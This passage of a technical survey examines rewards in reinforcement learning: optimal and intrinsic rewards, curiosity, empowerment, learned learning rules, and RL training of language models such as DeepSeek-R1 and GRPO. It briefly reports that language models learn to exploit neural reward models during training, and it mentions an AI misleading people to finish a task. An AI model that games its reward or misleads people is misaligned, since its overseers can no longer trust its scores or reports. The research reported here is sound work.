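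Language models weaken the critics' argument more, because they supply knowledge that the designer never wrote down. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues asked their system for an agent that raced in reverse and another that drifted as much as possible, and it produced each in one run. If a one-sentence request can replace months of expert work, designers can write rewards for far more tasks than Mathewson feared.

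Each sentence still produced a separate, specialist agent. A single agent with all these skills would need something like XLand's training, where the goal is one of the agent's inputs. The search is also slow. Sophy takes about ten days to train fully, and the 20 shorter training runs in each search add up to roughly 40 days of machine time. A system like this can prepare agents for tasks that somebody has described in advance, but it can't write a new reward during a race when something unexpected happens.

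## Rewards generated or learned inside the agent

Potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best, so it does little for an agent that can't reach the best policy. Real agents usually can't, because they see only part of the world, plan only a few steps ahead or have too little time to learn. A different reward might suit such an agent better, perhaps one that depends on its own hunger, memory or curiosity. Some critics of designer-supplied rewards also hope rewards from inside the agent would make it less narrow.

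### The optimal reward problem

A designer normally uses one reward both to judge an agent and to train it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate these roles. A fitness function, F, judges the agent's whole life, much as reproductive success does for an animal. A reward function, r, trains the agent during that life. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

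r\* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)], with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

- M is an environment, which the designer draws at random from a distribution P.
- A(r) is the agent A learning from the reward function r.
- h is the history of everything that happens to this agent in M during its life.

To solve the problem, a designer can simulate many lives under each candidate reward and keep the reward that produces the highest average fitness. One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which translates F directly into rewards, such as 1 for each meal if F counts meals. The optimal reward can't do worse than this candidate, and in experiments it did much better.

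### Food, water and boxes

In the hungry-thirsty experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid divided by barriers into four rooms. Food stays in one corner and water in another throughout the agent's life, but the corners differ from life to life. A meal relieves hunger for one step, and a drink relieves thirst for about ten steps on average. Fitness counts only the steps without hunger, so water matters only because a thirsty agent can't eat.

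Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the fittest agents:

| Agent's condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

They concentrate on the first two rows, because an agent is full for only one step after each meal. These rows differ by a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. If relief from thirst was too rewarding, agents drank so often that they ate too little.

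An agent with a fitness-based reward could in principle learn to drink, because drinking makes later meals possible. The thirst penalty makes this easier to learn by rewarding the drink immediately. The penalty reflects the fact that water helps in every life, and the agent's value estimates then add facts specific to its own life, such as where the water is.

A second experiment produced behaviour that looks like play. Two boxes stood in different corners, and a closed box contained food. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent less when a box was half open (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05), so agents learned to open boxes long before there was food in them. Once food appeared, they could eat immediately,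 while agents with the fitness-based reward still had to learn how.

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated if an animal does it for its own sake. In a longer article the following year, Singh and colleagues conclude that such behaviour differs only in degree from working for food. Eating and playing both contribute to an animal's evolutionary success, but eating does so more directly.

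### Why limited agents need a different reward

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) replace evolution with a human designer and ask whether the agent's reward should be the same as the designer's objective. In their main example, the designer wants an agent to eat as many worms as possible. A worm lies at the end of one of three dead-end corridors. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two.

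The agent can see a worm only when it is in the same cell. It plans using a model of the world that it builds from experience, but the model ignores which corridors it has just checked. Singh and colleagues report that an agent with a reward only for eating got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward they found raised the average to 408.7:

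r = 0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action from the previous step earns nothing extra, while repeating one from twenty steps ago earns about 0.94. The agent therefore keeps returning to corridors it hasn't visited recently. This reward only partly makes up for the agent's missing memory. In Sorg and colleagues' version of the test, an agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate about 55% more worms.

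Sorg and colleagues then let the agent see the worm but limited how far ahead it could plan. The longest route to a worm required planning eight steps ahead. At some shorter distances, the extra reward helped as much as two more steps of planning. It made no difference to an agent that could plan eight or more steps ahead, or to one that could not plan at all.

They conjecture that an agent with no limits would never need a reward that differs from the designer's objective. If so, internal rewards help because they compensate for the agent's limits, not because there is anything wrong with a designer choosing its goal. The advantage is still large, because every agent in the natural world has limits.

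### Learning a reward from many lives

Trying every reward on a list quickly becomes impractical. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjusted the reward gradually during an agent's life. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a neural network to produce the reward and trained it over many agents' lives. Their system has two loops:

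1. At the start of each life, the system picks a task and gives a new agent random weights.
2. In the inner loop, the agent acts and adjusts its policy to earn more reward from the reward network. The network bases this reward on the agent's whole history, including its scores on the task, but the agent does not train on those scores directly.
3. In the outer loop, the system adjusts the reward network so that the agent's learning leads to a higher total score over its life.
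4. The system repeats this with new agents until the reward network stops changing.

The reward affects the score only through the agent's learning. The outer loop therefore uses a meta-gradient, a gradient that passes through the agent's updates, to calculate how a change in the reward would affect the score.

Suppose an agent has a single weight, θ, which controls the probability that it opens a box. At θ = 0 the probability is 0.5, and it rises by about 0.25 for each unit of θ. The reward network gives a reward of η = 1 for opening the box. With a learning rate of 0.1, one inner update raises θ by 0.1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.025. If opening the box earns 4 points on the task, the expected score rises by 4 × 0.25 = 1 point for each unit of θ. The chain rule then gives

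d(score)/dη = d(score)/dθ × dθ/dη = 1 × (0.1 × 0.25) = 0.025

The result is positive, so the outer loop raises η. If opening the box lost 4 points, the result would be −0.025 and the outer loop would lower η.

A real life contains thousands of updates, too many to follow in this way. Zheng and colleagues follow the gradient through a limited number of them and use a value function to estimate the score for the rest of the life. They tested the system in four small gridworlds:

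| Gridworld | What was true in every life | Effect of the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | One hidden goal stayed in the same place | Agents explored new places until they found the goal, then returned to it |
| Random ABC | A was worth −1 to 1, B −0.5 to 0 and C 0 to 0.5 | Agents avoided B, tried A and C, then chose the better one |
| Key-Box | The same values applied, but the agent needed a worthless key to open the boxes | Agents learned to collect the key first |
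| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swapped values every 250 episodes | Agents became less committed to their favourite shortly before the swap |

In Key-Box, agents that trained directly on the task's score never learned to open a box. In Empty Rooms, two standard curiosity bonuses also encouraged exploration, but they kept distracting agents that had already found the goal. The learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once agents found the goal, because no agent's lifetime had included a second one. It would presumably stop too early in a world with two goals.

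The learned reward also helped agents that differed from those in training by having reversed controls, moving diagonally or using a different learning algorithm. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues trained a policy with a memory, much like DeepMind's AdA. This policy did better in the original worlds, because it had already learned how to move around, but it did poorly with reversed controls. New controls can make a policy's knowledge of how to act useless, while a reward may still apply because it encodes what to achieve.

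### Learning the learning rule

The outer loop can also change how an agent learns from its reward. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020), a system discovered both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. It found its own alternative to value functions. The resulting learning rule was trained only in toy environments but achieved reasonable results on Atari games.

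DiscoRL, which Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, extended this approach. Its agents make extra predictions that have no meaning at first, and the learned rule gradually gives them meaning. Some came to reflect upcoming large rewards, and others reflected how random the agent's future choices would be.

The version of the rule that learned from 57 Atari games also worked on Procgen and on DMLab-30, a set of tasks in 3D worlds. Oh and colleagues then trained a second version on all three sets, and tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. The rule also worked for agents much larger than those used in its training.

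This is a kind of broad skill, but it belongs to the learning rule. Each agent still learned its own environment from that environment's reward, so DiscoRL leaves the critics' complaint about specialist agents largely unanswered. Cooperative games would test the rule differently. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes how each agent's learning changes what its teammate experiences, and the teammate's learning then changes what the agent experiences.

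Researchers don't yet know the best way to discover such rules. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, note a severe lack of comparisons between methods. The amount of training required is another obstacle. *GREMLIN* trained its rule on 225 million steps, less than 1% of the experience behind DiscoRL's Atari rule, but its agents had much shorter lifetimes and received short lists of numbers instead of images.

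### Curiosity and the noisy television

Engineers can also write an intrinsic reward themselves. One common form of curiosity rewards an agent for being surprised. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation, and the bonus is the size of the model's error:

bonus = (predicted observation − actual observation)²

The bonus shrinks as the model improves, so the agent keeps exploring. This helps when the task's own reward is sparse. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a player scores no points until they have climbed down ladders, avoided a rolling skull and reached a key.

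But an agent can't learn to predict random events. Suppose a maze contains a television that shows a black screen (0) or a white one (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25, however long the agent watches. The error for a blank wall soon falls to zero. An agent that maximises a reward for prediction error will therefore stay in front of the television. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent then took far longer to learn to reach the goal.

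Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced the same year, measures novelty with two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has seen, and its error is the bonus. The agent no longer has to predict which screen comes next. Once the agent has seen the black and white screens often enough, the second network reproduces the numbers for both, and the bonus disappears. A television with endless new pictures could still distract the agent.

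With this bonus, agents that had never seen a human play beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* and occasionally finished the first level, but each agent still specialized in one game.

In the television study, Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone, without any game score, in 54 environments, and the agents did surprisingly well in many of them. The researchers suggest that game designers often lead players from one new thing to the next, so seeking novelty also earns points. The results are weaker evidence about the real world because it isn't designed that way.

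An agent can even benefit from avoiding surprise. Sorg and colleagues built a dark room of two cells that their agent could not tell apart, so its model could never predict movement there correctly. An agent rewarded only for worms kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward for this agent penalised places where the model stayed wrong and gave a small, temporary bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried, which led it to take the longer route around the room.

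They also tested a world in which a fan blew the agent away from the worm, an effect its model could not represent. The table shows the average number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps:

| Agent's reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Eating worms only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best reward found for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best reward found for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
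| Approximately optimal behaviour | 90.3 | 82.6 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other world, so an internal reward can be useful outside the environment that shaped it. But both worlds were small grids with the same kind of obstacle.

### Empowerment

Another intrinsic reward, called empowerment, favours situations in which the agent has many options. Zhou and colleagues give the formula for an agent in state s that is about to take T actions:

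Emp(s) = max I(s′; a₁, …, a_T | s)

The mutual information, I, measures, in bits, how much the agent's actions reveal about the state s′ that follows. Empowerment is the maximum of I over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

A robot at a crossroads can move to any of four cells, so its empowerment for one step is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a dead end, it can only leave or stay, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the floor at the crossroads were so slippery that every move took the robot to a random neighbouring cell, its empowerment would be zero, because it would have no control over where it went.

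A television that changes at random therefore adds nothing to empowerment. But if the robot can choose among 1,000 channels, its empowerment is about 10 bits, far more than at the crossroads. Whether these channels count as 1,000 states depends on how somebody described the world to the robot. Zhou and colleagues raise this as a general problem, because an agent may specialise in the quirks of whatever description it is given.

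Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that an agent's goals should determine which differences count. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café. This solution fits poorly with empowerment, which is meant to prepare an agent before it knows its goals.

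### Control over knowledge

Zhou and colleagues objected that such rewards tie an agent to its current environment, using a wooden fortress in Minecraft as their example. The agent also develops its knowledge only as far as this helps it earn the reward, even if organising it differently would be more useful elsewhere.

They propose representational empowerment, which measures an agent's control over its own knowledge. The agent keeps a library, Z, of skills and concepts, and can change it with operations, ω, such as combining two skills or altering one. The reward for a library is

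RepEmp(Z) = max I(Z′; ω | Z), where I(Z′; ω | Z) = H(Z′ | Z) − H(Z′ | Z, ω)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z′ | Z) is high if the agent could turn its library into many different libraries. H(Z′ | Z, ω) is high if the operations have unpredictable results, and a high value lowers the reward.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with short programs for playing melodies:

| Library | Variety | Unpredictability | Reward |
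|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" and "down" | 2.59 | 0 | 2.59 |
| "Move" and "repeat" | 4.17 | 0 | 4.17 |
| A neural melody generator and "repeat" | 4.39 | 0.75 | 3.64 |

The program "move" takes a direction as an input, so it replaces both "up" and "down" and leaves room for something else. The neural generator offers the most variety, but three-quarters of the changes to it have unpredictable results.

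Zhou and colleagues estimated these numbers by hand and did not train an agent. They acknowledge that the results depend on the available operations and on how one measures the difference between two libraries, both of which somebody has to choose. A high score also doesn't guarantee that knowledge will transfer. For example, a very flexible library of melodies would be useless in a desert, as would a wooden fortress.

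### Goals the agent sets itself

An agent can also generate its own goals and reward itself for achieving them. Researchers call such agents autotelic. To avoid wasting time on goals that are too easy or impossible, an agent can favour those on which it is improving fastest. Suppose its success rate at crossing a room stays at 95%, its success rate at guessing a noisy television's next screen stays at 50%, and its success rate at opening a door rises from 30% to 50%. The agent would practise opening the door and ignore the television, because watching it brings no improvement.

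XLand's task selection worked on a similar principle, although its designers wrote the selection rules and the vocabulary of goals. An autotelic agent also needs a set of possible goals and a way to tell whether it has achieved them. If a designer provides both, the agent chooses only the order in which it practises the goals.

Yamada proposes a "Self Modification Function" that would let an agent rebuild the part of itself that evaluates actions. The agent could then change its values as well as its current goal. The design is conceptual and includes no experiments.

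SIMA 2's self-improvement in ASKA is a more practical example. It took place in one game and started from an agent that already had broad skills, so it suggests that automatically generated goals can extend such an agent's skills, but not that they can give an agent broad skills to begin with.

### Several training signals in one brain

All these proposals still train the whole agent on one reward at a time. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, an essay with the same title as Glukhov's paper, Byrnes (2021) argues that animal brains need several separate training signals.

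A young bird has to learn both how to sing and when to practise. The better the song sounds, the higher the reward should be for the muscle movements that produced it. But practice should be more rewarding the worse the bird sings, because a bird that sings badly needs more practice. If the quality of the song is q, from 0 to 1, the reward should be q for the movements and 1 − q for the decision to practise. Adding the two into a single reward always gives 1, which leaves the bird no reason to sing better.

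Rewarding improvement would not solve this either, because a bird that improved slowly would find practice unrewarding and stop. Byrnes cites neuroscientists' evidence that birds have separate signals for the part of the brain that produces the song and the part that decides whether to practise.

A single signal could also distort perception. Byrnes imagines a camper, Ned, who opens his eyes to see a huge spider running towards him. If every part of his brain changed to make this bad experience less likely to recur, Ned might learn not to camp there, but he might also learn to keep his eyes shut or to stop recognising spiders. Brains seem to avoid this by training low-level perception to predict sensory input, whether good or bad.

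Byrnes concludes that reward maximisation within one lifetime can't explain everything that Silver and colleagues attribute to it. They could reply that an agent with several learning systems still counts as a reinforcement learning agent, and their article does allow agents to learn by predicting observations. Byrnes anticipates this reply and considers it reasonable, but doesn't read the article that way.

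The birdsong problem also depends on the bird's cognitive limits. A bird that could foresee the benefits of singing well as an adult would practise for those later rewards. Byrnes doubts that most birds can form such a thought. If they can't, they need a more immediate signal, much as Sorg and colleagues' agents did when they couldn't plan far enough ahead.

None of this requires the agent to choose its own rewards. Byrnes suggests that engineers supply separate signals to different parts of a network. A future AI might get one signal for inventing a better solar panel and another for describing its work honestly, so it has less reason to mislead people in order to finish the panel.

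Byrnes also notes that the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate an animal's rewards, seem to do little or no learning. If they learned to maximise a signal they calculate themselves, they could simply output a high number. This fits Sutton and Barto's view that an animal's reward lies outside the learning agent's control.

### What the designer still chooses

Each method moves some decisions into the agent or an automatic search and leaves others to the designer:

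| Method | What the agent or search determines | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal rewards | How rewarding water or play is | The fitness function and the environments |
| Learned reward network | When to explore and what to seek | The task scores and the range of tasks |
| DiscoRL | What agents predict and how they learn | The training environments and their rewards |
| Curiosity | Which places are still novel | The formula for novelty |
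| Empowerment | Which states offer the most control | The actions and the description of states |
| Self-set goals | Which goal to practise next | The possible goals and the test for success |

The reward is external in all of these systems if "external" refers to who set the rule, because the designer's choices determine which internal rewards an agent can have. The systems differ in how far the reward responds to the agent's experience, and in whether the designer has to judge every step or only the agent's whole life.

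This can save the designer a lot of work, and it partly answers Mathewson's complaint about defining a reward for every new environment. Once a search has found the right penalty for thirst, the agent can use it to learn where the water is in a new grid, without anyone counting how often it eats.

But the search covers only the environments the designer included. If water were poisonous in a new environment, the penalty would still encourage the agent to drink. People have a similar problem with sugar, which was valuable when food was scarce and is harmful in the amounts now available. A mistake in the fitness function would also carry over into the reward, as it would in Eureka.

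The designer could correct such errors by continuing to adjust the internal reward after the agent enters a new environment. The designer would then have to measure the agent's fitness there, which would again require a way to score behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen.

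## Language models trained with externally supplied rewards

Large language models are the most general AI systems in use. One model can write a program, solve a physics problem and draft a letter, and its developers have usually trained it on rewards they chose. However, reinforcement learning may have contributed little to this breadth, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of text before it receives any reward. The breadth of these models therefore doesn't clearly refute the critics.

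### From predicting text to earning rewards

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people have written. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is correct. One example is DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

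In the later reinforcement learning stage, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each new token is an action. The reward comes when the answer is finished. An automatic check computes a verifiable reward, for example by comparing the answer with a known one, running unit tests on a program or passing a proof to a proof checker. Such a reward is external, hand-written and usually fixed, but as in XLand, one rule can score a huge number of different tasks.

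Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an advantage, A, that compares its reward, r, with those of the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model can approach a question in a right or a wrong way, and picks the right one with probability 25%. It makes eight attempts, and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 for each success and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for each failure.

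Let a single weight, θ, control the choice, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At p = 25%, θ is −1.10. Raising θ increases the logarithm of a success's probability at a rate of 1 − p = 0.75, and reduces that of a failure at a rate of p = 0.25. GRPO multiplies each attempt's advantage by its rate and averages the results:

[2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × (−0.58) × (−0.25)] / 8 ≈ 0.43

With a learning rate of 1, θ rises to −0.67 and p to 34%. An update to a real language model changes billions of weights in far smaller steps. It also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a correct answer contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too.

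GRPO also limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability (a technique called clipping), and it often penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself.

If all eight attempts fail, the mean reward is 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once in only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts. This is the old problem of sparse rewards, which is central to much of the argument about these models.

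### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave one of the first detailed public accounts of this kind of training. DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what it could discover. R1-Zero earned one reward for a correct answer and another for separating its reasoning from its answer. The researchers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found that language models learn to exploit them in large training runs.

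At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero answered 32 questions 16 times each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although the rewards were not based on either habit.

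The base model may already have had these habits. The researchers note that its pretraining web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it could have learned ways of reasoning from them. If so, reinforcement learning would have made rare habits common.

### Better odds or new abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility by letting base models attempt each problem many times. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The ordinary average score is pass@1.

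A made-up test with two problems shows how the two measures can disagree:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model would almost certainly solve in 256 attempts.

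Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's results. The researchers read its solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one test, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

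They conclude that current training makes a model more likely to find solutions already within its reach. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which uses worked solutions from a stronger model, did better than its base model at every k.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models and divided their gains into three parts: finishing an answer before running out of tokens, getting finished answers right more often, and solving problems that the base model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. When tokens were scarce, most of the gain came from finishing, and giving the base models more tokens closed most of that gap. When tokens were sufficient, the gain was mainly in reliability. Newly solved problems, minus those the trained model no longer solved, never added more than 2.1 percentage points on the four main sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems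 that only the trained models had solved and confirmed just 3.5% of these gains.

This weakens the hope that reinforcement learning will keep finding new ideas by itself. It matters less for general intelligence as Legg and Hutter measure it, because their formula uses expected reward, which corresponds to pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. A doctor who makes the right diagnosis once in 256 attempts is incompetent, and training that raises the rate to nine in ten adds something important, even if the right diagnosis was always possible.

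The largest models in both comparisons had 32 billion weights. The tests also require the base model, and the companies with the strongest models don't release theirs, so outsiders can't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed to what those models can now do in mathematics or AI research.

### Problems the base model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a case where the effect of training is hard to describe as just improving a model's odds of success. They turned Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tapes they carry, into a programming language that no model could have seen before. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

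Training the model on a reward for passing all of a puzzle's tests achieved nothing, because no attempt ever earned the reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the model for the fraction of tests its program passed. Progress soon levelled off with almost no puzzles fully solved, but the model could now occasionally find a complete solution. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then improved abruptly and eventually solved all of the test puzzles.

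The partial credit was a form of reward shaping, but it lacked the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. Switching back to the strict reward removed the risk that the model would learn to pass only most of the tests. In separate experiments on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of what they had been trained on, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

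Training may also let a model solve new problems by making it more reliable at each step of a long solution. If a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the proof in about 0.08% of attempts. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it completes the proof in about 36% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains new abilities as the result of improving old ones. Whether an improvement counts as better odds or a new ability then depends partly on how long the problem is.

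*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills only in models that had already learned the component skills well enough. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all the training data for their small models, which nobody can do with a model trained on the web. They first trained the models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of the same length then raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on harder problems by as much as 42 percentage points.

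They also varied the share of pretraining material made up of simple problems set in a second context. When the share was 0.1% or less, reinforcement learning did not carry the models' skills over to that context. At 1% it did, even for problems with 20 operations.

Yue and colleagues may therefore have found little that was new because they tested standard mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers heavily.

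### Counting successes before training

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues measured how much success reinforcement learning needs in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026). They built small language models that play a text game about opening locked chests. In most games, the key works four times in five. In a few, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a different tool, such as a hammer. After the key fails twice on a reliable type of lock, switching tools is the better choice.

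When players switched tools often enough in the pretraining games, reinforcement learning taught the models to switch at the right time. When switching was very rare, reinforcement learning made it even rarer, because using the key kept earning rewards. Between these extremes, the model in almost every run learned to switch for either all nine types of obstacle or none.

The researchers could predict whether a run would learn before training it, by estimating how many groups of attempts would contain at least one successful switch. The chance of learning was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each group has 16 attempts, it would take about 2,200 groups to get 35 with a success. The number of successful groups needed depends on the model and the training settings, so these figures may not apply to larger models.

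No run learned one type of switch with the original training budget, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four to eight times that budget. An ability that looks out of reach may therefore only need more attempts, as long as the chance of success isn't practically zero. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that four training methods all failed on a path-finding task that the base model never solved, even though two of them ran about five times longer than the others. All four worked on an easier version, which the base model solved 20% of the time.

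More training on the same problems also brings diminishing returns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes each training method by how efficiently it uses computation and by the score at which its performance levels off.

A teacher can supply the first correct solution when a model can't find one itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of its ability. They then showed it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, which supplied the new ideas, and resumed reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times. Average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered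 it by 0.5 points.

Training can also make a model lose rare solutions while it gains new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training while others became unsolvable. An unchanged or falling pass@256 can therefore hide newly solvable problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to models settling on a common wrong approach before they have sampled the rare right one.

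### Rewards that carry no information

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, the reward might not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its score rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, 24.1 when they rewarded incorrect answers, and 21.4 when they rewarded answers at random.

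*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, which can strengthen habits that were already common. The rewards themselves should push a model in no particular direction. If clipping caps a token at 1.2 times its old probability, a token at 10% can rise only to 12%. A token at 90% has a cap of 108%, so clipping never restricts its rise. If the model's most common habits happen to be good, strengthening them raises its score.

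Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) made this argument, and Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the mechanism inside the network. When they showed Qwen only the beginning of a MATH-500 question, it could often complete and answer it. Llama and OLMo models could not. After training on false rewards, Qwen became better at predicting the memorised answers and worse at predicting the text of the questions. Yan and colleagues could strengthen or weaken this effect by adjusting particular neurons. On a test with no leaked questions, the gains were marginal, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

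*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) casts doubt on whether leaked questions fully explain the effect of random rewards. Its experiments used training data absent from Qwen's listed sources, and the paper attributes the effect to changes in how varied the model's outputs are.

On either explanation, a rising score on a familiar benchmark is poor evidence that a model learned to reason from a reward. Sun and colleagues' result can't come from memorised answers, though, because nobody had published solutions in their new language.

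### A reward for confidence

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) came close to directly testing the critics' claim. They kept the training problems the same and replaced only the reward. Their method, Intuitor, uses GRPO but rewards a model for its own confidence instead of for correct answers.

The reward is the model's confidence, averaged over the whole answer. Confidence is how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. In a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0. A prediction of 70% for one token and 10% for each of the others scores 0.43, and a prediction of 97% for one and 1% for each of the others scores 2.08.

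A Qwen model with 3 billion weights trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives its scores, in per cent, on two mathematics tests and two coding tests:

| Reward during training | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | CRUXEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
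| The model's most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| The model's confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

With the confidence reward, the model did slightly worse in mathematics but clearly better in coding, which it had not been trained on. This is some of the critics' best evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their reward transfers better because it scores the whole answer, not just the result.

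Engineers still wrote the formula for the confidence reward, as they do for a curiosity bonus. Qwen models also improve on some tests when trained with random rewards, which makes it hard to tell how much information the confidence reward supplied, although Zhao and colleagues report gains with Llama and OLMo too. Confidence is a useful guide only if the model tends to be right when it is confident, which it must already have learned in pretraining. If the model were confidently wrong about a topic, the reward would strengthen the mistake.

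### Tasks no program can check

A general agent also has to do tasks that have no answer key, such as giving advice or writing a good letter. Practice on checkable tasks does seem to help with other checkable tasks. The models in Yang's study were trained almost entirely on mathematics, yet in all 16 cases where the base model had enough tokens, the trained model was also more reliable in physics. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports improvements on coding tests other than the one used for training. On one of them, the median number of steps per task fell from 150 to 98. The base model had often failed on that test by a small margin, and its median failed run passed 86% of the required tests.

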